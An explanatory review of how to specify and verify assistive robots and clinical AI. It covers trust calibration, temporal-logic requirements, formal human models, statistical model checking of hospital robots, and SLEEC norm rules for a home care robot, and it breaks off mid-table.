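# Specifying trustworthy autonomous agents that assist a human, in healthcare and human-robot interaction

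## Why the human belongs in the specification

An assisting agent is a robot or program that acts or gives advice with little supervision while a person stays involved in the task. Examples include care robots, wheelchairs that share the steering with their user, and software that reads medical images. Engineers build and check such an agent against a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. The specification for a pump or a lift can deal almost entirely with the machine, but with an assisting agent the outcome also depends on what the person understands, accepts, ignores or forgets how to do.

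Two cases serve as examples throughout. In one, a robot helps somebody at home to dress, stand up and walk after an illness. In the other, a program reads scans or patient records and advises a clinician, who makes the decision.

Suppose the home robot's one central requirement is that the person must never fall while the robot is present. The robot meets it by carrying most of the person's weight on every walk. The person, who could have regained the strength to walk alone, does not regain it, and falls on the first day the robot is away for repair. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar tension in rehabilitation, where a robot has to keep someone upright but also stay out of the way as much as possible, or the therapy does no good.

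Suppose the clinician's program must detect 95% of patients with a dangerous condition and correctly clear 95% of those without it, and it meets both requirements. One patient in a thousand has the condition. Among 100,000 patients, the program flags 95 of the 100 who are ill and 4,995 of the 99,900 who are not, so about one alert in 54 is genuine. A clinician who has dismissed fifty false alerts will dismiss later ones quickly, and eventually one of those will be genuine. Parasuraman and Riley wrote in a 1997 review of how people use automation that false alarms commonly lead people to neglect a system, often because its designers ignored how rare the condition is when they traded false alarms against misses.

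### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of following the agent's advice or leaving the task to it. An agent is trustworthy when it deserves a person's reliance for a given task in given conditions. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap from a UK research programme on autonomous systems, uses "trustworthy" more broadly, for systems whose design, engineering and operation produce good outcomes and limit harmful ones.

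Trust influences whether people rely on a system but does not determine it. A nurse may trust a program but not open it because the ward is busy. Lee and See list workload, lack of time and operators' confidence in their own skill among the factors that affect whether trust leads to reliance. A questionnaire about trust is therefore poor evidence of what people will do.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the agent performs the task at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the agent's performance overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also consider specificity, which is whether a person trusts a particular function at a particular moment or the system as a whole. Someone with unspecific trust may watch a robot button shirts without a mistake for a month and conclude that it can catch someone who falls.

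Over-reliance means following the agent when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley call these failures misuse and disuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with transport accidents. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take over as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in after a navigation fault, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In an example of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected their automated controllers.

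Appropriate reliance means following the agent when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Calibrated trust alone does not produce this. If a program is right nine times in ten and a clinician knows it, her best policy without other information may be to always follow it, which means accepting every error it makes. To avoid those errors, she needs some sign of which answers are wrong. Measures of reliance therefore count individual decisions.

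Parasuraman and Riley use a further term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance and leave the operator with whatever job remains. Both opening examples are better described as abuse than as a fault of the user.

### Safety, liveness and four ways of checking

Formal specifications usually combine safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, with liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. In an example from Kress-Gazit and colleagues, an aircraft's control system must never be in take-off and landing mode at once, and it must eventually be able to reach cruising altitude. In temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about order and time, G means "always" and F means "eventually", so the aircraft's requirements become G ¬(takeoff ∧ landing) and F cruise.

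An assisting robot needs both safety and liveness properties, because a robot that never moves satisfies many safety properties without helping anyone. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) rewrote 146 requirements for a robot that helps a person dress. They used the restricted English of FRET, a NASA tool that translates such sentences into temporal logic. One requirement is that the robot must stop moving immediately when it loses track of the user. Another originally called for corrective action "in a timely manner", which they changed to within 30 seconds. The deadline makes a violation observable. If the robot only had to act "eventually", nobody could observe a violation, because the action might still come.

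These numbers came from one expert's experience of dressing experiments in the laboratory. The same expert defined a "high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions as a probability of at least 0.9, so a robot could miss one potential collision in ten and still meet the requirement. Writing a requirement this precisely makes it possible to check, and also lets readers see choices they might dispute.

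Kress-Gazit and colleagues sort the techniques for checking a system into four approaches, listed here from the most exhaustive to the most realistic. The most exhaustive need the coarsest models, and the most realistic give the weakest guarantees.

- **Synthesis** generates the system automatically from its specification. Kshirsagar, Kress-Gazit and Hoffman produced robot controllers for handing objects to people in this way.
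- **Formal verification** examines a model at design time and either establishes that a property holds in every possible behaviour or returns a counterexample. Model checking is its automatic form, and researchers have applied a probabilistic model checker called PRISM to an assisted-living scenario.
- **Runtime monitoring** checks the system while it operates, so that it can shut down or switch to a safe mode. Rafiq and colleagues monitored a robot during assisted dressing and adjusted its behaviour as the task went on.
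- **Testing** runs the system, often in simulation, on a selection of situations. Araiza-Illan and colleagues tested the code of a robot that hands objects to people, with automatic monitors judging each run.

The answer depends on the assumptions in the specification, whichever approach engineers choose. Abeywickrama and colleagues illustrate this with a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. Without assumptions about the surroundings, a synthesis tool allows for walls that move and hit the robot, so it reports that no controller can meet the requirement. Adding the assumption that walls stay still solves the problem, but engineers can't assume that a person stays still. According to the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), researchers instead treat the person as an adversary who does the worst possible thing, a collaborator who shares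 control, or an agent whose behaviour is uncertain.

### What changes when a person is involved

A robot near a person has to be safe and also seem safe to that person. Kress-Gazit and colleagues expect this to require a considerable safety margin in some cases. A person will flinch if a robot arm passes two centimetres from their face, even if it never touches them, and in the dressing task a user moving into the robot's path is a listed hazard. But a smooth, friendly robot may look more capable than it is and invite over-reliance, so it isn't enough to require that people feel safe. The roadmap's aim for interactive robots is an appropriate level of trust, which will sometimes mean that people trust the robot less.

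The robot also needs to estimate how far it can rely on the person. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe this as the robot trusting the human, and name two things to measure: whether the person can perform the task at all, and their current state, such as how tired they are. The walking robot uses both to decide when to step in. Underestimating the person leads to the unwanted help in the opening example, while overestimating them can lead to a fall.

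Users also change over time. People grow less cautious with familiar machines and cut corners, and they may give less control input as they come to trust the automation. They may also show less emotion as the novelty wears off, which is a problem for a robot that relies on facial expressions. Fatigue varies over the day, and ability improves or declines over months. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a child using a powered mobility device, who needs different help as their skills develop. A check based on how a user behaved in the first week may therefore be unreliable by the sixth month.

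People also differ, and no model of a "typical" human exists. Engineers often handle uncertain inputs with assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the guarantee holds only as long as the input meets a stated condition. If the condition is that the user keeps still, the guarantee never covers a user with a tremor. Kress-Gazit and colleagues still see some value in this approach, because a written assumption shows where the guarantee ends and lets designers plan for when it fails.

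Current requirements reflect little of this. For *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) drew 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers. They judge that existing requirements concentrate on technical correctness and do not capture teamwork adequately, and they found no case studies with ethical requirements. SLEEC rules, which express social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norms in checkable form, address that gap. When researchers sorted the 146 dressing requirements into the taxonomy's six categories, 48 fell under safety and one under monitoring how well the human and the robot perform over time. A hazard analysis of a single task would naturally lean toward safety, but only monitoring over time would catch a harm like the walking patient's lost strength.

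The roadmap leaves two specification questions open for human-robot interaction: how to specify the robot's perception, reasoning and behaviour, and how to infer a person's mental state during the interaction from sparse, noisy sensor data. For example, a person who pauses with an arm halfway into a sleeve could be confused, in pain or having second thoughts.

Healthcare raises three questions about specification. The first is how to specify a "black box" model, whose workings nobody can read as rules. The second is what explanations should contribute, and whether they are faithful, meaning that they describe what the model actually responds to. The third is the role of pre-trained models, which developers train on other data before adapting them to the clinic. All three are harder to answer because clinical expertise was never written down as rules. Abeywickrama and colleagues can list some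 requirements for a diagnostic specification, such as stable answers across instruments and operators and coverage of different severities. The rest is harder to specify because the visual features behind a fine judgement are ambiguous and experts vary in how they read them.

### The weakness of "matches the expert"

When developers have no rules to write down, they can collect experts' judgments on a set of images and require the program to match them. Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that a task's requirements sometimes exist only in this form. Such a requirement is measurable, but it restricts only the program's answers on the sampled images, and a program can give the right answers for reasons unrelated to disease.

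The roadmap's example is the detection of COVID-19 in chest X-rays early in the pandemic. Many developers had trained their models on positive and negative images from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models. Their positives were 408 images, mostly from figures in scientific publications, and their negatives were 112,120 images from a single US hospital. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The models did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals.

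To find out what the models had learned, the researchers then mapped the image regions that influenced the predictions. The maps often highlighted the markers that show left and right on an X-ray, whose style differed between the sources. Swapping in a marker typical of the positive set raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 significantly more than swapping random patches did. Patient positioning had a similar effect. Researchers use the term "shortcuts" for such cues, which predict the label in the available data but are irrelevant to the disease.

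DeGrave and colleagues found that testing a model at another hospital is not enough, because some shortcuts also work on the other hospital's data. Positioning differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets, so a model could rely on it and still pass. Harm to patients was probably limited. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the team's department at the University of Washington, that clinical use of these models was likely rare or nonexistent.

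Newer and far more capable models still have this problem. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined six sets of multiple-choice questions about medical images. Across 13 configurations of open models, average accuracy was 62.63% with the image and 53.96% without it. The models may well use images in other circumstances, as the researchers say, but they achieved most of that score without them.

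A more direct test is to change the evidence and check whether the answer changes. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, digitally erased lesions and asked the same yes-or-no question again. Nine commercial models were correct on 82.9% to 88.8% of the images with a lesion, but still reported the lesion in 41.1% to 61.6% of the images from which it had been erased. Imperfect erasure could explain some of this, since specialists accepted only 20 of 36 sampled erasures as complete. On those 20, however, the models still reported the lesion 43.3% of the time.

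The study's measure comes close to a better requirement. For each image the researchers made a control copy, with an edit of the same shape elsewhere and the lesion intact. They then computed an evidence sensitivity gap:

gap = share of erased images answered "absent" or referred − share of control images answered "absent" or referred

A program that always gives the same answer scores zero, and so does one that only detects editing. The nine commercial models scored between 0.269 and 0.470. A small model that the team trained on such edited images reached 0.758, with 84.9% of lesion images correct. But on unedited pairs of colonoscopy images from the same patients, it did no better than its base model. Developers can train to this requirement as they can to any other, so a specification that adopts it would also need to require testing on unedited pairs.

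A shortcut places a hidden limit on when a clinician should trust a program. A clinician who has watched the program agree with colleagues for a year has good reason to trust it in that department. But if the agreement depended on the style of the markers or the way staff position patients, that trust becomes too high once the department changes either, and the clinician may see nothing different on the screen.

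## Describing human behaviour in a formal model

Engineers who want a guarantee about an assisting agent have to write down what they assume about the person it assists. These assumptions about the person's behaviour, ability and state make up the human model, which a specification or planner uses. In the assume-guarantee reasoning introduced earlier, the agent's guarantee depends on them.

Suppose the home robot runs a medication routine with three prompts: come to the kitchen, take the tablets, and confirm that you have taken them. The routine succeeds only if the person answers all three, and the specification requires success with a probability of at least 0.8. If a user answers each prompt independently with probability 0.95, the routine succeeds with probability 0.95³ = 0.857, which meets the requirement. For a user who answers each prompt with probability 0.85, the probability of success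 drops to 0.614, and the same robot fails the requirement. The guarantee therefore holds only for users who answer each prompt with a probability of at least about 0.93, and a careful specification would state that condition next to the guarantee.

A designer can also change the robot to need less from the person. If it repeats each unanswered prompt once, the less responsive user answers within two attempts with probability 1 − 0.15² = 0.9775, and the routine succeeds with probability 0.934. This calculation assumes that missing the first prompt doesn't make the person more likely to miss the second. But someone who missed the first because their hearing aid was on the bedside table will miss the repeat too, and if most misses are like that, the true probability of success stays near 0.614. Independence is an assumption about the person, just as the 0.85 is, but it is easier to overlook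 because it never appears as a number.

### Checking every listed behaviour

A modeller can avoid guessing probabilities by listing what the person might do and requiring the property to hold whatever they choose. Webster, Dixon and colleagues took this approach in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* (2015) for the Care-O-bot, a commercially available home robot with an arm and a tray. The robot operated in a suburban house that the University of Hertfordshire had fitted with more than 50 sensors. Its high-level decisions followed 31 if-then rules, such as lowering the tray when it was raised and empty. The team rewrote the rules in a language for modelling agents, and software then translated them for SPIN, a widely used model checker.

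In the first version, the scenario ran from noon to 9 p.m., and every hour the simulated resident did one of six things: watch television, go to the living room, go to the kitchen, send the robot to either room, or do nothing. The team checked four properties. Two required the robot to go where the resident sent it, and another required it to offer its company to someone who had been watching television for an hour. The last concerned medication:

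G (time = 5 p.m. → F B(medicine due))

Here B means that the robot holds the statement as a "belief", a stored value that its rules can use. SPIN explored 302,160 states in about ten seconds and found no violation.

This result covers every sequence of the six actions, but real residents do many other things. The team therefore used a log of one person who lived in the house for about four and a half days. It has 569 entries, such as getting into bed or preparing a hot drink. They first replayed the log exactly, but the full log was too large for SPIN, so they verified only the first 21 hours. A replay covers only one history, but engineers can compare it with what the real robot did in those hours.

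In the next version, the simulated resident could choose freely among 26 activities. Real activities overlap, since a person can sit at the table, eat and take medicine at once, so the following version replaced the list with 133 combinations from the log. This raised the number of states to more than four million and the checking time to about 14 minutes. All four properties held in every version.

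Each refinement weakened the assumption about the resident and made the result more convincing, but the log covers one person for less than a week, and the model assumes that every sensor reading is correct. The medication property requires only that the robot register that the medicine is due. None of the four properties requires the person to hear a reminder or swallow a tablet. No robot could guarantee that if the resident is free to do anything, so a requirement about the outcome must account for how likely the person is to respond.

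### Estimating success from simulated runs

Statistical model checking uses such probabilities. A program simulates the model many times, checks each run against the property, and uses the share of runs that satisfy it to estimate the probability that the property holds. The method can handle models that are too complex for exhaustive checking because it doesn't explore every possible behaviour.

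A research group at the Politecnico di Milano has applied the method to hospital robots. In the simplest model in *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, 2020), a patient follows a robot down an endless hallway. The robot starts and stops at random, regardless of the patient's condition. The probability that the patient collapses from exhaustion while the robot is moving is negligible for the first five minutes but passes 90% after two hours. A requirement covering only collisions would have missed this risk.

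*Formal Verification of Human-Robot Interaction in Healthcare Scenarios*, by Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, presents the group's fuller model, which adds a controller that takes fatigue into account. The model consists of hybrid automata, which are diagrams of states in which quantities such as speed or fatigue change continuously according to an equation. The automata exchange signals, so a "start" signal from the controller can change the state of both the robot and the patient.

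- The robot's automaton has states for standing idle, accelerating, travelling, slowing down and recharging, and a separate automaton tracks its battery.
- The patient's automaton has states for resting, walking and having collapsed. The patient obeys each instruction only with a set probability. At regular intervals the program also draws a random number, and if it exceeds a threshold the patient starts or stops walking unprompted. The patient cannot wander off in another direction.
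- The controller reads the sensors periodically and decides when the pair should walk, rest or let the robot recharge.

Two equations describe fatigue F, where 0 means fully rested and 1 exhausted:

walking: F(t) = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−λt)

resting: F(t) = F₀e^(−μt)

F₀ is the fatigue at the start of the current spell of walking or resting, and λ and μ set how fast the person tires and recovers. The walking curve approaches 1 without reaching it, so "exhausted" has to mean that F is close enough to 1. For a healthy young patient with λ = 0.005 per second, the paper gives 23 minutes of non-stop walking before exhaustion, when F is about 0.999.

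In the main experiment the robot leads one patient to a doctor's office. The controller orders a rest when fatigue passes 0.9 and lets the patient continue once it has dropped to 0.3. The run fails if the patient collapses or the battery runs out. The property of interest is P(F≤τ success), the probability that the patient eventually arrives, within a time limit τ. (This F is the temporal operator "eventually", not fatigue.)

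| Patient | Walking speed | Exhausted after | Time limit | Estimated probability of arriving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, healthy | 18 cm/s | 23 min | 300 s | 0.717 to 0.817 |
| Elderly, healthy | 8 cm/s | 14 min | 300 s | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Severe respiratory disease | 5 cm/s | 4.6 min | 1,000 s | below 0.098 |

The intervals for the two healthy patients overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that the older one does better. The result for the patient with respiratory disease follows from the equations. With a recovery rate μ of 0.001, lowering fatigue from 0.9 to 0.3 by resting takes ln(3)/0.001 seconds, or about 18 minutes, which is longer than the time limit. In the simulation, the patient stopped after 200 seconds, set off again at 1,200 and had to stop again at 1,400, before reaching the office. The controller worked correctly, so the low probability should lead the designer to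 change the plan, perhaps with a wheelchair or a nearer room, rather than raise the fatigue threshold.

How many runs does such an estimate need? A standard bound gives

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the largest acceptable error and δ the acceptable risk of exceeding it. For ε = δ = 0.05 this comes to 738 runs, whatever the true probability is. Halving the error to 0.025 takes four times as many, about 2,950. Uppaal, the tool the Milan group uses, can often stop earlier because it recalculates the interval as results come in, and some of the group's later estimates took about 400 runs. But these figures limit only the error that comes from sampling. If λ is wrong for the patient in question, more runs will just give a more precise answer about somebody else.

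### What different human models can express

Fatigue and random choice are only two aspects of a person. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (Askarpour, 2020) surveys other ways to model people and sorts them into cognitive, task-analytic and probabilistic models. Models of human error appear in all three groups. The medication routine shows how the three groups differ.

| Kind of model | What it describes | Example from the routine | Main limits |
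|---|---|---|---|
| Task model | The job as a hierarchy of steps | Walk to the kitchen, fill a glass, swallow the tablets, confirm | Shows correct performance unless someone adds errors, and rarely carries over to another task |
| Cognitive model | The knowledge and reasoning behind the steps | The user thinks they took the tablets at lunch | Large, and hard to translate into a form that a checker can use |
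| Error model | Ways of departing from the plan | The user takes the tablets twice | Depends on a list of errors that suits the task |
| Probabilistic model | How often each behaviour occurs | The user answers a prompt with probability 0.85 | Needs a large amount of detailed data |

Only cognitive models represent why somebody relies on a machine too much or too little. Programmable user models, for instance, represent the machine's actual state separately from what the user believes it to be. A checker can then find cases where the two differ, as when a patient leans on a walking robot that has stopped carrying their weight. According to Askarpour, programmable user models are easier to adapt than SOAR and ACT-R, two large simulations of human thought. SOAR also allows only one operation at a time, so it can't represent someone who signals to a robot while walking towards it.

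Probabilistic models suit requirements like the 0.8 above, but Askarpour doubts that the data for them exist. Phone and camera records show a person crossing a room but not handing an object to a robot's gripper. The survey also describes how engineers might use such models to justify a cheaper safeguard when the action that causes a hazard has a probability far below 0.001%. To support even 0.001% with 95% confidence, they would have to observe about 300,000 opportunities for the action without seeing it once, and few developers of care robots could collect that much evidence.

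Leaving human errors out of the model is even riskier. *Modeling Operator Behavior in the Safety Analysis of Collaborative Robotic Applications* reports that adding operators' mistakes to a safety model exposed hazards that the analysis had missed. In *Analyzing the impact of human errors on interactive service robotic scenarios*, Lestingi, Manglaviti and colleagues (2023) added human errors to the hospital models. They started from a taxonomy by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, which separates the visible form of an error from its mental cause. The eight visible forms are repeating an action, reversing two actions, omitting an action, acting late, acting early, substituting an equivalent action, adding a harmless action, and adding one that ruins the plan.

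The researchers built six of these into their automata and gave each simulated person a profile, such as "inattentive" or "busy", that made certain errors more likely. In one scenario, a robot escorts a patient and helps a doctor fetch equipment. With ordinary profiles, the mission succeeded within 700 seconds about 80% of the time. An inattentive patient reduced this to about 55%, and a patient prone to sudden medical problems reduced it to about 25%. An "inexperienced" doctor, who is more likely to get unsafely close to the robot, had no effect in this scenario because the doctor walked about five times as fast as the robot and rarely came near it. In another scenario, where the doctor and robot work side by side, the same profile cut the probability of success by more than 70%.

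These comparisons help a designer decide where to focus effort, for example on a clearer signal for patients or on training staff. They don't predict how often real missions would fail, because the researchers had no data on real errors and chose the rates arbitrarily. The choice of errors also depends on the task. The researchers left out repetition because nobody in their scenarios can start walking twice in a row, but in a medication routine repetition means a double dose. The model also records only what an error looks like, so it doesn't distinguish a patient who didn't hear an instruction from one who heard it and refused, although a care robot should respond to them differently.

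### Fitting the model to data

If engineers can't specify a realistic model of a person in advance, they can try to learn one from recordings. *Model-Driven Development of Service Robot Applications Dealing with Uncertain Human Behavior* (Lestingi, Bersani and Rossi) presents an algorithm that builds the human automaton from logs of actions and fatigue. After each sequence of actions, the algorithm selects the equation that best fits the fatigue signal and checks whether the rate matches an existing state. For example, people recover faster sitting than standing, so the algorithm adds a new state for sitting when it appears in the logs.

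The training data were 5,407 simulated runs of a single scenario, in which computer-controlled avatars represented the people. Collecting the same amount of data in a physical hospital would have taken 21 days of non-stop operation. The learned model had ten main states, including running, carrying a load and walking with assistance, while the hand-made model had only standing and walking.

The researchers then compared both models with 500 runs of five other scenarios. In one of them, the hand-made model predicted that the mission would succeed within ten minutes 95% of the time. The learned model predicted 79%, and the observed rate was 74%. Across all six scenarios, at the longest time limit, the hand-made model overestimated the success rate by 6 to 21 percentage points, which was more than the sampling error of 5 points. The learned model was within 6 points of the observed rate.

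It is less clear how far this applies to patients. The test runs used fatigue signals from real physical trials, and a human operator controlled the simulated people, but no real patient followed the robot. The experiment does show that the algorithm can recover behaviour the designer left out. The algorithm learns which actions people take but not yet how likely each one is, so it could discover that a patient sometimes ignores a prompt without learning how often.

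Language models can act as more flexible simulated users. A designer can describe an 80-year-old who is hard of hearing and tired of being reminded, and the model will produce a reply to every prompt. These replies can reveal situations that nobody thought to list, much as the resident's log added activities to the Care-O-bot model. Using them to estimate a probability is harder to justify, because the designer would first have to compare the simulated user's refusals, delays and misunderstandings with those of real residents, just as the Milan group compared predicted and observed success. A simulated resident's 95% response rate is not evidence about the 0.85 user unless the figure came from people like that user. Plausible wording doesn't remove the need for this comparison, because the guarantee depends on how often people respond, which a reader can't judge from a transcript.

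### When the person changes

The 2023 hospital model draws a new fatigue rate each time the patient walks, so the simulated patient varies from run to run. However, the average rate stays fixed, while a real patient's average changes over months of recovery or decline. Engineers use the term "drift" for such a change in the process being modelled.

Drift can be sudden, as when a stroke or a new medicine changes somebody's abilities overnight. It can be gradual, as with a recovering patient or the child mentioned earlier who outgrows the settings of a powered mobility device. It can also recur. Suppose a user answers 98% of prompts in the morning but, tired by evening, only 80%. A model that uses a single average of 89% predicts that the three-prompt routine succeeds with probability 0.70 at any hour. The actual probability is 0.94 in the morning, well above the requirement, and 0.51 in the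 evening. The robot needs separate assumptions for morning and evening, since retraining on recent data wouldn't help.

A runtime monitor can check the assumption while the robot is in use. For the medication routine, it could count unanswered prompts. If the assumed response rate is 95%, the monitor could raise an alarm when the user has missed at least four of the last 20 prompts. When the assumption holds, 1.6% of 20-prompt windows will still contain enough misses to cause a false alarm. If the response rate has slipped to 85%, only 35% of windows will reveal it.Requiring eight misses in 60 prompts lowers the false alarm rate to 1% and raises detection to 70%, but at three prompts a day the window takes 20 days to fill. A sudden fall to 50% is much easier to detect, because the user will then miss four prompts in about eight. A designer therefore has to decide how long a person can safely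 receive the wrong kind of help, and set the window accordingly.

For physical tasks, the monitor often has to infer a person's state from indirect signs. Lestingi and colleagues suggest measuring heartbeat with a wearable device, or tracking the distance between robot and patient in the hallway, because a patient who falls behind is probably tiring. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point to cars that track a driver's gaze and recommend a break when the eyes stop moving. They ask whether a similarly simple check for inattention could trigger safety measures across many kinds of robot.

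A robot can detect a change from such signals, but not its cause. A patient who pushes less on the walking robot's handles may be tired, losing strength, or trusting the robot to do more of the work. The cause matters because the robot and the patient adapt to each other. If the robot treats weak pushing as a sign of weakness, it will give more support, the patient will push even less, and the robot will increase its support again. Kress-Gazit and colleagues warn that such feedback loops can settle into undesirable patterns, and they call for research that verifies the safety of behaviour emerging from long-term interaction. To break the loop, the robot could occasionally reduce its support under safe conditions and see what the patient can do.

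Once a monitor detects a broken assumption, the robot should stop relying on the guarantee that depended on it. Shutting down immediately is not always safe. A robot that freezes while helping someone out of a chair may cause a fall, so it should first bring the person to a stable position. In the medication routine, the safe mode might be to alert a carer and let them decide about a late dose. When the user's behaviour changes gradually, engineers can estimate it again, update the model and repeat the verification. If the user now answers 85% of prompts, the three-prompt routine will fail that check, and the designer will have to change the routine or bring in another person to help.

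## Turning norms of care into rules a machine can check

A robot that alerts a carer about a missed dose may be acting against the user's wishes. Whether it should do so anyway depends on how to weigh the user's choice against their safety, and data on how often the user answers prompts can't settle that. Published principles for AI include respect for both, but they don't specify what the robot should do if the user hasn't taken their tablets by 8 p.m.

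SLEEC rules express such norms in a form software can check. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into five stages: listing the agent's capabilities, writing rules with stakeholders, checking the rules, building them into the agent, and verifying that the agent obeys them. A team that runs into a problem can return to an earlier stage, but it should not deploy the agent if it can't solve the problem.

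ALMI, for example, is a prototype home robot with an arm, for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps the user cook a simple pasta dish and calls for support if the user is lying on the floor or a fire breaks out.

### From a principle to a rule

Capabilities come first because they determine which norms matter. A camera that can detect a fall can also film visitors, which raises privacy questions. Norms can also require new capabilities. For example, a robot that recognises when somebody is unwell needs a way to summon help. ALMI's developers chose its two tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Later work on norms added more capabilities, such as checking whether the user is busy before announcing a meal.

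To write the rules, ethicists, lawyers, developers, regulators and users start from principles and look for a proxy for each one, meaning something the robot can detect or do that stands in for the principle. ALMI's proxy for autonomy is assent. The robot uses voice recognition to establish whether the user agrees to a call for help. The resulting rules have this general form:

when *trigger* and *condition*, then *response* within *time limit*, unless *other condition*, then *other response*

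The trigger is an event, such as an alarm. Conditions depend on measures, which are values the robot can look up, such as whether the user is busy. An "unless" clause is a defeater, and it suspends or replaces the normal response. If a rule has several defeaters, the last one whose condition holds takes effect. Three of ALMI's rules are:

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MealTime | InformUser within 10 minutes | userOccupied: RemindLater |
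| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes | (no defeater) |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | not humanAssents: not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes |

The defeater in R3 is a ban, so the robot must not call at any point in those four minutes. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) define the rule language in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*. They require every ban to have a time limit so that no rule can disable an action permanently.

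### A fall and a fire

R2 and R3 conflict if a user falls, does not assent to a call, and the smoke alarm then sounds. Counting in minutes from the fall, R3 forbids a call until minute 4. If the alarm sounds at minute *a*, R2 requires a call by minute *a* + 2. The robot can obey both rules only if the deadline comes no earlier than the end of the ban:

*a* + 2 ≥ 4, so *a* ≥ 2

If the alarm sounds less than two minutes after the fall, no robot can obey both rules. For example, if the alarm sounds at minute 1, the robot must call by minute 3 but must not call before minute 4.

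Calinescu and colleagues shorten the ban to one minute. R2's deadline can't come before minute 2, and the ban ends at minute 1, so the rules never clash when the fall comes first. (Their prose describes a reduction from three minutes, but the rule in their table has four. A three-minute ban would clash only with an alarm less than one minute after the fall.)

*Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Burholt, 2024) presents SLEEC-TK, a set of tools that can find such conflicts automatically. It translates each rule into tock-CSP, a process algebra, or notation for describing systems by the events they can go through. The event "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time. The tool combines two rules and uses the model checker FDR to search for a dead end, where the rules allow no further event or allow only time to pass.

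Getir Yaman and colleagues give the example of a firefighting drone that must fly home within a minute of a critical battery signal if the air is cool, but must not fly home for five minutes after sounding its alarm. FDR found that these rules can conflict. In the case it found, the drone sounds its alarm 13 seconds after the battery signal. After another 47 seconds, the minute is up, and the drone can neither fly home nor wait any longer.

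After the repair, ALMI's rules still have the same problem if the fire comes first. Suppose the alarm sounds at minute 0, and the user falls at minute 1.5 and refuses help before the robot has called. R2 requires a call by minute 2, but the one-minute ban forbids one until minute 2.5. This happens whenever the user falls between one and two minutes after the alarm and the robot has not yet called. Getir Yaman and colleagues would count this as a conflict, because their definition requires that the agent can continue from every situation both rules allow. Another defeater could fix this by lifting the ban if the alarm is already sounding when the user falls.

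The shorter ban also affects users when there is no fire. If a conscious user refuses help, the robot must now wait one minute before it may call, instead of four. After that minute, the rule neither requires nor forbids a call. The stakeholders may find this acceptable, but they should decide it as a question of autonomy, since the change was originally made to reconcile two deadlines.

### The person who cannot answer

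R3 has a more dangerous fault. An unconscious user can't assent, so the condition "not humanAssents" is true and the robot must not call for help. The rule is internally consistent, so a search for contradictions won't find the fault. To find it, the checker must also be given a description of the robot's purpose.

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, provide this kind of check in a tool called LEGOS-SLEEC. It translates the whole set of rules into logical formulas and searches for a sequence of events that satisfies all of them. Users can add two kinds of statement to the rules:

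- A purpose is something the agent must be able to do. If no sequence satisfies both the rules and the purpose, the rules are over-restrictive.
- A concern is something that must not happen. If some sequence obeys every rule and the concern still occurs, the rules are insufficient.

For R3, the purpose is to call support for an unresponsive person on the floor. No sequence satisfies both, so the rule is over-restrictive.

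Checking all the rules together also reveals problems caused by several rules in combination. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and must leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. It must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall, but the designers wanted it to stay with the user for the first 30.

The two tools interpret a response with no time limit, such as RemindLater in R1, differently. In SLEEC-TK, the response may come at any later time, whereas Feng and colleagues treat a missing limit as zero, so the response is due immediately. A team that uses both tools should state every time limit explicitly.

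Calinescu and colleagues' repaired rule, R3′, applies the ban for at most one minute, and only if the user is responsive and does not assent. The robot now needs a new measure, userResponsive, and a new ability to sense it, so the team must revisit the list of capabilities after the logical check. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that the robot ask "Are you okay?" and use a deep-learning model to detect a response.

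### How a repair can get lost

In the fourth stage, developers use the rules to label training examples and to write guardrails, which are software that monitors the running robot and blocks forbidden actions. Calinescu and colleagues describe a guardrail for R3′ that prevents a call unless the user assents or a higher-priority trigger, such as a smoke alarm, applies. Giving smoke alarms priority is useful, and would resolve the clash with R2 in either order, but the printed rules don't include it. Their description of the guardrail omits the responsiveness condition.

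| Person on the floor, no fire | R3 | R3′ | Guardrail as described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assents | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes | Call allowed |
| Responsive, does not assent | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute | Call blocked |
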